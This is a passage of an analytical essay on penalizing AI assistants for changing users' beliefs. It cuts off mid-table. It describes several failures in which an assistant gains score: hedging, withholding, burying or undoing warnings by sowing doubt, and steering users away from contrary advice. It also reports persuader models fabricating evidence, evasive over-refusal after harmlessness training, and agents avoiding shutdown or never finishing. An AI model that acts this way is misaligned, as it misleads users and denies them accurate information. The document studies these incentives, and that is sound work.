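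The same can happen with a belief. Suppose the assistant sends the user a link to an article in the evening. The user still gives the danger a probability of 0.2, so the penalty is zero. Overnight the user reads the article and moves to 0.95. When the assistant next speaks, the baseline is 0.95, so the assistant is never penalized for the change.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent took this action and then did nothing more. The designer compares it with a prediction in which the agent does nothing at all. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at one later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues (2019) add up the differences over all later moments. When the penalty is on belief change, the rollout has to predict what the user will read, remember and infer, and language models are only moderately good at predicting even the immediate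 effect of a conversation.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a rollout of this kind treats every action as the agent's last. If a robot jumps, the rollout can't take its landing into account. An assistant that starts with a simplified explanation and intends to refine it would be penalized for the simplification as though it were going to say nothing more. Lindner et al. suggest using the agent's own plans for the rollout.

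Even with rollouts, an assistant could arrange the offset in advance. Suppose that before answering, it tells the user that it often gets questions about medicines wrong. This doesn't change what the user thinks about the two medicines, so it incurs no penalty under a stepwise baseline. But if the user now thinks a warning is only four times as likely when the pair is dangerous as when it is safe, the plain answer raises their probability of danger to 0.5 instead of 0.95. The assistant still gets a reward of 1 for the answer, but its penalty is 0.22 nats instead of 1.34.

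### When people want the agent to undo something

People often want an agent to undo an effect, although so far this has looked like a fault. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. People want it to close the door behind it, which undoes something it did.

A stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo the effect of what it said. In one example, an agent opens a door, and a vase will break unless the agent closes the door again. With rollouts, a stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so saving the vase would count as a change. With an inaction baseline, the agent gets a smaller penalty if it closes the door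 and the vase survives. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues now recommend the inaction baseline over the stepwise one they favoured in 2019. The grid worlds in the 2020 paper tested side effects and interference but not offsetting, so the door example is an argument rather than an experimental result.

The equivalent in conversation is correcting a misunderstanding. Suppose the warning about the two medicines also makes the user suspect a third, safe medicine, raising their probability that it is dangerous from 0.1 to 0.6. If the designer counts this belief too, the misunderstanding adds 0.75 nats to the penalty. With an inaction baseline and a measurement at the end, the assistant can remove that penalty by explaining that the third medicine is safe. With a stepwise baseline, it has already incurred the 0.75 nats, and the correction adds another 0.55. Unless the grader rewards corrections,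 the assistant then scores higher by leaving the user confused.

The inaction baseline rewards an agent for making an honest correction, but also for talking the user out of a true warning. The stepwise baseline discourages both. Lindner and colleagues make the same complaint about physical effects and conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved.

### Where to draw the line

For Krakovna and colleagues, whether an agent should undo an effect depends on the purpose of the task. The agent should close a door that it opened only to get to the shops, but it should not undo the rescue of a vase that it took off the belt to keep intact. They propose to let the impact penalty allow all offsetting and to make the task reward protect the results that matter. In the vase world, the agent would receive a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for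 the rescue, so it would lose reward by letting the vase break.

For an assistant, this means basing the reward on what the user believes over time instead of giving it once for the text of the answer. If the assistant gets a reward when the user's credence is 0.95 but not when it is 0.25, making the user doubt the answer removes the penalty but also the reward.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, questioned whether designers could do this for large tasks. People want a cure for cancer because of everything that patients will do with the extra years, and no reward function will list all of that. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and suggested resetting the baseline once the agent completes its task, though she called the idea a bit hacky. An assistant under such a rule could freely correct misunderstandings until it finished its answer. After that, the rule would penalize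 any attempt to reverse the answer's effects, but it would also penalize correcting misunderstandings that came to light later, as most do.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to paying for completed states:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue those states regardless of their side effects.
- Many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and reward accumulates along the way.
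- An agent that keeps earning after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The first objection is particularly serious for beliefs. An assistant that earns a reward for as long as the user believes its answer has an incentive to protect that belief, for instance by steering the user away from a pharmacist who might disagree. It has this incentive even if the answer is wrong, as long as the grader doesn't know that.

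Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This works well for the door, because the agent opens it before reaching the goal, and for the rescued vase, because its survival comes after. They leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal.

The effects of conversation seem harder to sort in this way. The same warning gives the user a true belief about the two medicines and a false belief about the third. If the goal is to give the warning, both beliefs are consequences of it, and the rule would forbid the assistant to correct the false one. If the goal is for the user to have accurate beliefs, the rule gives the right result, but the designer has to know which beliefs are accurate. A penalty on belief change was attractive partly because it seemed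 to avoid needing to know this.

Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is desirable, but warn that reversing old changes can cause serious harm because people may have made decisions based on them. A user who heard the warning in January may have changed prescriptions and told their family by March. With an inaction baseline, the assistant could still reduce its penalty in March by persuading the user that the warning was mistaken. Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a limited period, so that it can undo temporary effects within that period but has no incentive to reverse older ones. The agent could still offset unhelpfully within the period, and effects that appeared after it would not be penalized.

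### Has anyone observed it?

No published experiment appears to show a trained system offsetting a belief. The evidence for offsetting comes from grid-world agents that put a vase back on a conveyor belt, and the extension to beliefs is a theoretical derivation. The kitchen experiments by Klassen and colleagues don't settle whether agents would offset beliefs, because their agents were not penalized for changing beliefs and so had no penalty to cancel by undoing those changes.

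Offsetting raises the assistant's score only under three conditions. The grader has to reward the answer and not withdraw the reward when the assistant later undermines it, the designer has to measure belief against an inaction baseline, and training has to cover enough of the conversation for the assistant to gain from a later turn. An assistant trained on single replies could offset only within a reply. The vase agents met all three conditions and had so few actions available that they could discover offsetting by trial and error. A language model would have to discover that answering and then sowing doubt scores well, and that sequence is longer and less reliable than burying the answer or leaving it out.

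## Which changes to the penalty remove which failure?

A stepwise baseline stops offsetting, but the assistant still has reasons to hedge, refuse or go unheard. Researchers have suggested more thorough changes to the penalty. Setting the penalty weight λ to zero removes all four failures, because the plain answer about the two medicines then earns 1 and no other reply earns more. But a redesign is only useful if it also discourages the behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent. Two earlier cases can test this: the invented story about two safe medicines, and the sales pitch that earns 0.5 by moving a customer from 0.5 to 0.7.

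### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted useful work from a low-impact AI, and their most direct suggestion is to leave its message out of the penalty. They add a device that sends a random message if the AI never starts, so that any message O could appear with the AI on or off. The penalty becomes

R = max | P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O) |

where V is a combination of values for the many quantities that describe the world, X means that the AI ran, and ¬X means that it did not. Both sides of the comparison contain the same message, so anything people do because they read it cancels out. The penalty still covers whatever the AI does by other means, such as taking over other computers.

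For a belief-change penalty, the designer would compare the user's belief after the assistant's warning with the belief the user would hold if the random device had produced the same words. A user who can't tell the two sources apart ends up at 0.95 either way, so the penalty is zero. The plain answer then scores 1 at every penalty weight, the hedge scores 0.6 and a refusal scores 0. An answer that the user ignores, or that the assistant later talks them out of, also scores 1, so it no longer beats the plain answer.

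This depends on the user not knowing who wrote the message. Someone who knew that a warning came from a random device would keep their belief at 0.2, and the full penalty of 1.34 nats would return. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with this by sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running, but a company that offers the public a named assistant can't do that.

The exemption also covers the invented story, since the story is part of the message. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their method confines the risk to the message but does not make the message safe. That would be a large gain with an AI that could otherwise build factories. A chatbot affects people almost entirely through its messages, so exempting them nearly removes the penalty. The remaining penalty would matter more for an agent that could also delete a leaflet from the user's files or edit a web page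 they were about to read.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a narrower exemption, based on results. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners announce a year later that the advice was good. The penalty compares the world in which the AI gave good advice with one in which a random pick turned out equally well. If the AI chooses one of a thousand stocks, and the announcement means that this stock beat all the others, a random pick would succeed one time in a thousand. The AI can therefore make a lucky outcome much more likely, but it can only bring about worlds that a random pick could also have led to.

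A similar rule for the medicines might exempt only changes in belief that a pharmacist later confirms. The penalty would still apply to the invented story, since a competent pharmacist would not confirm it. But the designer would need someone who knows the right answer, and the assistant would have a reason to influence that person. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that making the announcement the AI's goal would be very dangerous, because it is only loosely connected with what the owners want.

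### Charging for influence beyond the information

A short proposal on an online alignment forum tries to separate what an AI tells people from everything else it does to them, in order to define manipulation for use in an impact penalty. Penalizing every effect on a person's behaviour seemed wrong to its author, because the AI might then hide from people to avoid influencing them.

The proposal models the person with HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The result is supposed to approximate what the person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, but this works only if long reasoning can be split into short pieces, which is uncertain. The author preferred HCH to a simulation of the person's next hour because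 HCH can reflect the person's long-term values, which the author most wanted to protect.

Suppose an action a conveys information x. The AI estimates how HCH would answer a range of questions q if the AI took the action, and how it would answer if the AI did nothing (∅). HCH receives x in both cases. The action has little influence beyond its information if

HCH(x, q | a) ≈ HCH(x, q | ∅)

for the questions in the range.

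In the medicine example, x is the statement that the two medicines interact dangerously. For simplicity, suppose the modelled person reacts to it as the user does. The modelled person then reaches 0.95 in both cases, so the plain answer is not penalised, and the assistant gains nothing by hedging, refusing or burying the warning. Offsetting is now penalised, because if the assistant gives the warning and then sows doubt, the modelled person ends at 0.25 in one case and 0.95 in the other, a difference of 1.70 nats.

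That penalty disappears if the assistant can count the doubts as part of x. A commenter asked where x comes from and whether the AI may choose it freely. If it may, the rule permits any action whose effect the AI could have achieved with some argument. For example, the commenter said, pulling a gun on someone would be acceptable if an argument could have put them in the same state. The author had already conceded that x could itself be manipulative, and hoped only to reduce manipulation to what can be done with text. The invented story therefore goes unpenalized, as it does when the designer exempts the message.

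A more general objection is that an action might barely change the answers to the chosen questions but greatly change what happens when people act on them. One suggestion is to include questions about whether the person approves of the AI's conduct. The earlier worry that an AI might force people to give the expected answers applies here too.

Another commenter asked why an AI that can predict HCH shouldn't just ask HCH what to do. The author replied that it may be easier to establish that a plan affects someone only through certain information than to work out what the person would conclude, but had no strong argument for this. The claim is plausible for a plain statement of fact, where the AI can compare two similar predictions without getting either exactly right, but less so for a long conversation, in which tone and emphasis affect how the person interprets everything else.

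The designer could make the proposal stricter by fixing x as an honest summary of what the assistant knows, and comparing the user's actual belief with what they would believe after reading that summary. In the medicines example, the reference belief is then 0.95 instead of 0.2. The plain answer receives no penalty, the hedge receives 0.83 nats, and a refusal or an ignored answer receives 1.91 nats. This version penalizes all four failures, but the designer has to know what an honest summary would contain.

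### Charging for harm to the other person's prospects

Klassen and colleagues avoid that requirement by rewarding their robot for how well a human can be expected to do after it finishes. At the last step of its task, the robot's reward is

r′ = α₁r + γα₂ E[ V(h, s) ]

where r is the ordinary reward for the task, s is the state in which the robot leaves the world, and h is everything the human has observed. V(h, s) is the total reward the human can then expect to earn. The average E covers the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants, α₁ and α₂ set the weights, and γ discounts later rewards. Because V depends on what the human has seen as well as on the state of the world, the same kitchen can be worth less to someone who has the wrong idea of where things are.

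In a simulation by Klassen and colleagues, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and a human comes into the kitchen. The human can't see inside closed cupboards and has not watched the robot. The robot and the human each lose one point for every action they take. Klassen and colleagues compared their robot with one that ignored the human and one that considered the human but assumed the human could see everything. The table gives the points the human lost because of what each robot did.

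| Experiment | Possible problem | Their robot | Ignores the human | Assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The dishes are not where the human expects | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | The utensils are not where the human expects | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | As in A, but the human checks only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ (cannot finish) | 0 |
| D | The robot knocks over a sign warning of a wet floor | 0 | −10 | −10 |
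| E | An open cupboard reveals food that has expired | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In A, B and C, their robot was uncertain whether the human would want dishes or utensils, so it gave up four extra points to put both back. In D, it took a two-point detour around the sign, which kept the human from slipping. These results support the idea that a robot can protect people's beliefs without a penalty on belief change. But the researchers wrote the human's possible strategies by hand and calculated their values in advance, and no chatbot developer has such a list for its users.

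In E the robot succeeds by hiding a true fact from the human. If it leaves the cupboard open, the human sees the food, doesn't notice that it has expired, eats it and falls ill. The robot prevents this by closing the door, which takes one step. Throwing the food away or labelling it would have protected both the human and anyone who opened the cupboard later, but the robot couldn't do either. Even if it could, closing the door would earn more reward as long as it took fewer steps, because the human in the experiment does equally well either way.

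The same reward can be applied to the medicines. Suppose taking both costs the user 10 points and avoiding the combination costs 4, perhaps for a second appointment. The user will avoid it if they think the danger is more likely than 0.4. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.1 and no discounting, the rewards are:

| Reply | Task reward | User's prospects | Total | Total with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −4 | 0.6 | 0 |
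| Hedge | 0.6 | −4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Refusal | 0 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Ignored answer | 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain answer, then doubt | 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Without the cap, the plain answer is best and all four failures lose reward. This changes if the truth itself would do harm. Suppose the warning would frighten this user into stopping all their medicines, losing 30 points. The plain answer then earns −2, less than a refusal, and an answer that the user ignores is best. A fuller reply explaining which medicine to stop would do better than any of these, but an assistant that hasn't learned to write it has the same reason to withhold the warning as the robot had to close the cupboard.

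This reward also does not account for people who only want to know something. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to represent tasks whose goal is knowledge, such as finding out where an object is. If a user asks about the medicines out of curiosity and will never take either, a false answer does not change their prospects, so it does not reduce the assistant's reward.

The last column of the table shows a capped version, which Klassen and colleagues suggest for designers who want a robot to avoid harm but don't want to reward it for improving people's lives. It replaces E[V(h, s)] with the smaller of that value and the human's prospects before the robot started. The kitchen experiments did not include it. In the medicine example, the user begins with prospects of −10, so the capped term is −10 after every reply. The assistant earns nothing extra for leaving the user better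 informed and loses nothing by burying the warning or undoing it, so only the grader's reward gives it a reason to answer.

The cap comes from *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It illustrates the cap with an agent that plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for others. Without the cap, the agent leaves the doll closer to most of them, but with the cap it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would inconvenience one agent. *Be Considerate* warns that a capped agent might still do harm if it does just enough good to offset that harm. An assistant whose warning saved its user six points could then persuade them to waste six without changing the capped term.

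Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues identify another problem with rewards of this type. The agent receives the term for other people's prospects only when it finishes, so if those prospects are poor, it has an incentive never to finish. They prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards are not discounted, and the agent always has some way to finish. A chatbot that earned reward for each reply would not meet the first condition, and might keep a conversation going to postpone the penalty.

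However, the weight on the other agent's reward is easier to choose than λ. In one experiment, two agents share a key to a factory. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key whenever its weight on the second agent's reward exceeds about 0.011. A small weight is enough because keeping the key does so much harm, whereas a belief-change penalty is largest for the warnings that help people most.

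### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Designers can also use the truth as the reference point. Abdulhai and colleagues define belief misalignment for a single fact as

M = (1/n) ( |φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀| )

where φ is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false, b₀ is the listener's belief at the start, and bₙ is the belief after n messages. With several facts, they add up the distances. M is positive if the speaker has moved the listener away from the truth and negative if the listener has come closer. Subtracting M from the task reward, with a weight of 1, gives these results for the two medicines:

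| Reply | M | Net reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| Hedge | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored answer | 0 | 1 |
| Plain answer, then doubt | −0.025 | 1.025 |

All four failures now receive less reward than the plain answer. The invented story has an M of +0.75, so its penalty is as large as the reward for the true warning. The sales pitch moves the customer by 0.2, and if the product is not worth buying, a weight above 2.5 makes the penalty larger than the gain from the pitch. The same weight increases the reward for the warning, whereas the original penalty discouraged both the pitch and the warning.

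Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way in a simulated conversation where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Other language models played the buyer and estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house's features. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment was 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model and 0.11 after the best reinforcement learning run. Task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The researchers consider this loss insignificant, though it is about a quarter. It is hard to interpret, because a seller who stops misleading buyers should probably arrange fewer viewings. A simpler method, fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations, cut misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward.

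This is the best experimental evidence for any of the redesigns in language models, but the setting was unusually favourable. The designers knew every relevant fact about the house, and the simulated buyer was not told to be suspicious. The experiment shows that a model can learn to leave a listener with more accurate beliefs when its trainers know which beliefs are accurate.

Accuracy can be a goal in planning as well as in training. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith gave a planning program points for each true belief held by the other agents in its world. In one puzzle, eight agents each start with a secret and can move around and make true or false announcements. The program needed 4 actions to reach its basic goal. When it also earned points for true beliefs, it found a 19-action plan that satisfied 63 of the 128 preferences.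 At most 64 could be satisfied together, since nobody can believe both a statement and its opposite.

When the program earned points for spreading false beliefs instead, it found plans to do that too. In both cases truth was scored against the program's own beliefs, so a program that was wrong about the medicines would earn full points for "true" beliefs by convincing everyone else of its mistake.

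An outside check moves this problem to whoever does the checking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the example of a football referee who trusts the linesmen to show what a perfect check would achieve. If video review catches every mistake after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct call, the referee does best by reporting whatever they think most likely, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. But developers may have no infallible check. If the grader wrongly believes that the medicines are safe together, the assistant loses 0.75 for the true warning and gains 0.15 for a false reassurance that moves the user's belief to 0.05.

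A weaker requirement is that the assistant not make people's beliefs worse. Kanwal and Tran propose this for beliefs that shape preferences, requiring that the error in them not grow over time, on average. A designer could measure the error with KL divergence or a standard score for forecasts. The requirement would rule out the invented story. It would permit hedging, refusing, being ignored and offsetting in the medicine example, since each leaves the user no further from the truth than before. Like the cap on prospects, it gives the assistant no reason either to evade or to inform.

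An accuracy reward can also encourage exaggeration, because people don't all update their beliefs as Bayes' theorem prescribes. A standard model, due to the economist David Grether, raises the likelihood ratio of the evidence to a power β, and people with β below 1 react too little. The plain warning in the example is 76 times as likely if the medicines interact as if they don't, so its likelihood ratio is 76. A user with β = 0.5 reacts as if the ratio were 8.7, and raises their probability of an interaction from 0.2 to 0.69 instead of 0.95. To bring that user to 0.95, the assistant would need to sound as though it had evidence with a ratio of nearly 5,800.

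An assistant could learn to do this from simulated listeners. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, trained small language models to follow updating rules of this kind. Training cut the error in the simulated beliefs by 26.5 per cent with settings the models had not seen. Error here means departure from the specified rule, whether or not the resulting belief is true. The researchers also trained persuaders, and those that practised on varied listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those that practised only on Bayesian ones. An accuracy reward would direct that skill towards true beliefs, but it would not stop the assistant from frightening or flattering people into them.

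### Removing the incentive to influence

Each of these schemes puts a price on some effect of the assistant's words. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead change how the agent calculates its task reward, so that it can't profit by influencing people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. An ordinary agent maximises

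E[ U(a, Z_a) ]

where U is its total reward, a is its action and Z_a is the delicate part of the world as it develops after that action. Their agent maximises

E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where ā is a default action. It receives credit for what its action achieves by other routes, calculated as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default.

Farquhar and colleagues' main example is an agent on its way to buy ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as though the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route.

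A penalty of 11 for pushing would work too, but only because the designer knows exactly what to forbid. The agent also does not try to keep the person's position fixed. If the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short route. (The example shows what the agent lacks an incentive to do. It has no incentive to rescue anyone either.)

If we treat the user's beliefs as the delicate part, the plain warning still gets a reward of 1, because the grader rewards its text whatever the user believes. There is no penalty to avoid by hedging, refusing, being ignored or offsetting. The sales pitch gets its reward of 0.5 only because the customer's belief rises, so holding that belief at 0.5 in the calculation reduces the pitch's reward to zero. The method therefore separates the warning from the pitch without any penalty weight.

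The separation works because the grader's score doesn't depend on what the user learns. If the grader rewarded understanding, the warning's reward would also pass through the user's belief, and the calculation would remove it. This training therefore can't give the assistant an incentive to be understood, though it doesn't give it one to be ignored either.

User ratings create a further difficulty, because many developers train assistants partly on these ratings, and a user's rating of a warning depends on whether it convinced them. If the calculation holds the user's belief at 0.2, it needs a prediction of how a user who remains unconvinced would rate the reply. That user may prefer to hear that the medicines are safe, so the assistant could get a higher reward by agreeing.

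Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They tested this in a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an assistant with no incentive to mislead can still spread a mistake to everyone who asks.

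The method is also hard to apply outside simulations. Over more than one step, designers generally can't learn from experiments what the reward would have been if only the delicate part had developed differently, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to draw a causal graph of the situation, at least partly observe people's beliefs, and decide which beliefs count as delicate.

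### Rules about means

A developer can also drop the measure of influence and penalize particular ways of influencing people. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this on language models that they were training to persuade. Their models played prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and had three turns to convince a simulated juror using a fixed list of evidence. The reward was

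r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f − 0.3 Σ xₖ

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probability of convicting before and after the argument, f rewards correct formatting, and xₖ is 1 if another model judged that the prosecutor had used forbidden tactic k. The list had 11 tactics, including fabricated evidence, threats and impersonating an authority. This reward pays for belief change and penalizes only the means.

Without the penalty, training a 4-billion-parameter model raised the average shift in a stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86, but fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. With the penalty and a written guide to the forbidden tactics, use of those tactics fell by 56.7 per cent, while belief shift rose by only 27.3 per cent. Adding examples of honest persuasion before the reinforcement learning cut the tactics by 72.1 per cent and raised belief shift by 31.0 per cent. Models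 can therefore learn to persuade with fewer forbidden tactics, though less effectively than without the penalty.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive tactics. Fabrication and other distortions were harder to reduce. The form of the penalty may be part of the reason, although Wei and colleagues did not test this. The model loses 0.3 for each tactic only once per case, however often it uses that tactic, so a prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence can invent more without further penalty.

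Such a rule does not penalise the plain warning about the medicines, so the assistant has no reason to hedge or refuse. It penalises the invented story if the judge recognises the story as false, and the sales pitch only if it uses a listed tactic. The rule would also let the assistant bury a warning, because the 11 listed tactics don't include vagueness or omission.

AI companies' written rules for their assistants cover these failures. Anthropic, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, asks the model to avoid being deliberately vague, to share relevant information by default and not to influence people by bypassing their reasoning. The model may decline to answer, but should do so openly. OpenAI, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. It also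 counts selective emphasis, concealing relevant facts and refusing to engage with controversial topics as ways an assistant could wrongly steer a user.

Rules like these address hedging, withholding and steering directly, and they allow a model to change someone's mind completely with a good explanation. Their effect depends on training. When Wei and colleagues gave models a written guide to the forbidden tactics but still rewarded only belief change, the models used 6 to 14 per cent fewer such tactics at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the forbidden tactics, but they used them anyway. Training a model to recognise fabricated evidence with nearly perfect accuracy left its use of forbidden tactics almost unchanged.

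A rule against vagueness is harder to enforce than one against threats, because a judge has to know how much the assistant knew. Combining such a rule with a belief-change penalty would also leave the two in conflict. At λ = 1, the assistant would prefer the plain answer about the two medicines to the hedge only if the penalty for vagueness exceeded 0.72, and to refusing only if the penalty for refusing exceeded 0.34.

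The table compares each failure's score with the plain answer's when the grader reads only the text. "Gains" means the failure can score higher, "equal" means it scores the same, and "loses" means it scores lower.

| Penalty or replacement | Hedging | Withholding | Ignored answer | Offsetting | Lies and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty, measured at the end | Gains | Gains | Gains | Gains | Charged by size of belief change, like honest answers |
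| Exempt the message | Loses | Loses | Equal | Equal | Free if done through the message |
| Charge for influence beyond the information | Loses | Loses | Equal | Loses, unless the doubts count as information | Free if they count as information |
| Charge for harm to prospects | Loses, unless the truth would do harm | Loses, unless the truth would do harm | Loses, unless the truth would do harm | Loses, unless the truth would do harm | Charged only if they harm the person |
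| The same, capped (medicine example) | Loses | Loses | Equal | Equal | Charged only if the person ends worse off than at the start |
| Reward accurate beliefs | Loses | Loses | Loses | Loses | Lies charged if the grader knows the truth; manipulation towards the truth rewarded |
| Path-specific objective | Loses | Loses | Equal | Equal | No reward through beliefs, but no charge |
| Penalize listed tactics | Loses | Loses | Equal | Equal, or loses if the doubts break a rule | Charged if listed and detected |

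## What do language models trained under similar pressures do?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with an explicit penalty for changing users' beliefs and then measured how informative its answers became, so the available evidence is by analogy. It comes from training or instructions that discouraged harmful content, wrong answers or political partisanship, and from experiments that rewarded belief change instead of penalizing it.

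### Paying for belief change

Wei and colleagues trained language models to act as prosecutors, rewarding them for raising a juror's belief in guilt. Without a penalty on tactics, the smaller model ended up fabricating evidence in 73 per cent of cases with a neutral juror, who started with a 0.5 probability of convicting, and in nearly all cases with a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1. Fabrication also increased in two settings not used in training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

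The researchers then looked at 8,800 sets of arguments to see which of 42 tactics were associated with the largest belief shifts. Misrepresenting evidence, fabricating it and pressing the juror to change their mind were near the top, but so were some legitimate tactics, including appeals to logic. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a more benign result, in which a small Llama model rewarded for persuading a larger one learned to put more information into its messages.

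The earlier derivations predict that if a reward for belief change increases both information and fabrication, a penalty should discourage both. But reversing a reward doesn't always reverse the behaviour. There are far more ways to leave a stubborn juror unconvinced than to convince one, so these experiments help to show what changes a listener's mind, but not what a penalized model would leave out first.

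### Evasion after harmlessness training

The best-known case of evasive language models is in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The models learned from people's comparisons of replies, with some comparisons based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy if a user expressed any displeasure.

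The researchers concluded that they had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. The stock responses scored at the very top of the harmlessness range, where the comparison data had few examples. Collecting more of the same data would not easily have fixed this, because crowdworkers had been asked to pick the more harmful of two replies. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

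Later the same year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) reported that models of this type were still often evasive on sensitive subjects, giving canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Its own models, which learned harmlessness from AI feedback, were "virtually never evasive". Human raters were also now instructed to prefer the more nuanced and transparent of two equally harmless replies. Under this rule, the older type of model's harmlessness ratings fell late in training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, a habit that had earned high scores under the earlier instructions.

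Harmlessness training is fairly similar to a belief-change penalty in that a canned reply does no harm, just as a refusal changes no beliefs, and only the reward for helpfulness favors saying more. Raising the share of helpfulness prompts had roughly the effect that lowering λ would have. But harmlessness training mainly affects sensitive requests, and refusing some of those is justified, whereas a belief-change penalty would apply to any question on which the user is mistaken, even if a full answer would harm nobody.

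### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company abandoned this approach. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information.

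The replacement judges the reply instead of the request. The reward is

r = h × s

where s measures how far the reply complies with safety policy, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance, and h measures how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why it can't and offering safe alternatives.

The researchers compared a refusal-trained model with a new model that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They scored safe replies for helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The new training raised the average score by more than a point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the new model's replies more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and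 the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's.

So a model can become much less evasive without becoming less safe, at least when refusing was a poor way of being safe. On ambiguous requests, the new model still withholds operational detail and gives only general guidance. This is deliberate vagueness, though the model often tells the user what it is leaving out. A score of 2 on the helpfulness scale requires only safety education or general advice, so much of the gain on malicious prompts probably came from replacing bare refusals with explained ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research with the same aim, and its own method keeps a model's refusals but makes them more constructive.

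Multiplying the two scores also changes the incentive to refuse. Subtracting a penalty can push a useful reply below zero, so a refusal that scores zero can beat it. Multiplied scores never fall below zero, and a refusal that gives no help cannot outscore a reply that is at least slightly useful and slightly safe.

The same change would remove a belief-change penalty's incentive to refuse outright, but not its incentives to hedge or to give answers that users ignore. Suppose a designer multiplied the grader's reward by e^(−λD), where D is the belief change in nats. In the example of the two medicines, refusing would score 0 at every λ, so it would never be best. But the hedge would score 0.6e^(−0.22λ), which is more than the plain answer's e^(−1.34λ) once λ exceeds about 0.46. A plain answer that the user ignores would still score 1.

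### Learning to say "I don't know"

The closest thing to an experiment that varies λ involves penalties for wrong answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned r, which the researchers varied. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should abstain when p is below (1 + r)/2.

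| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
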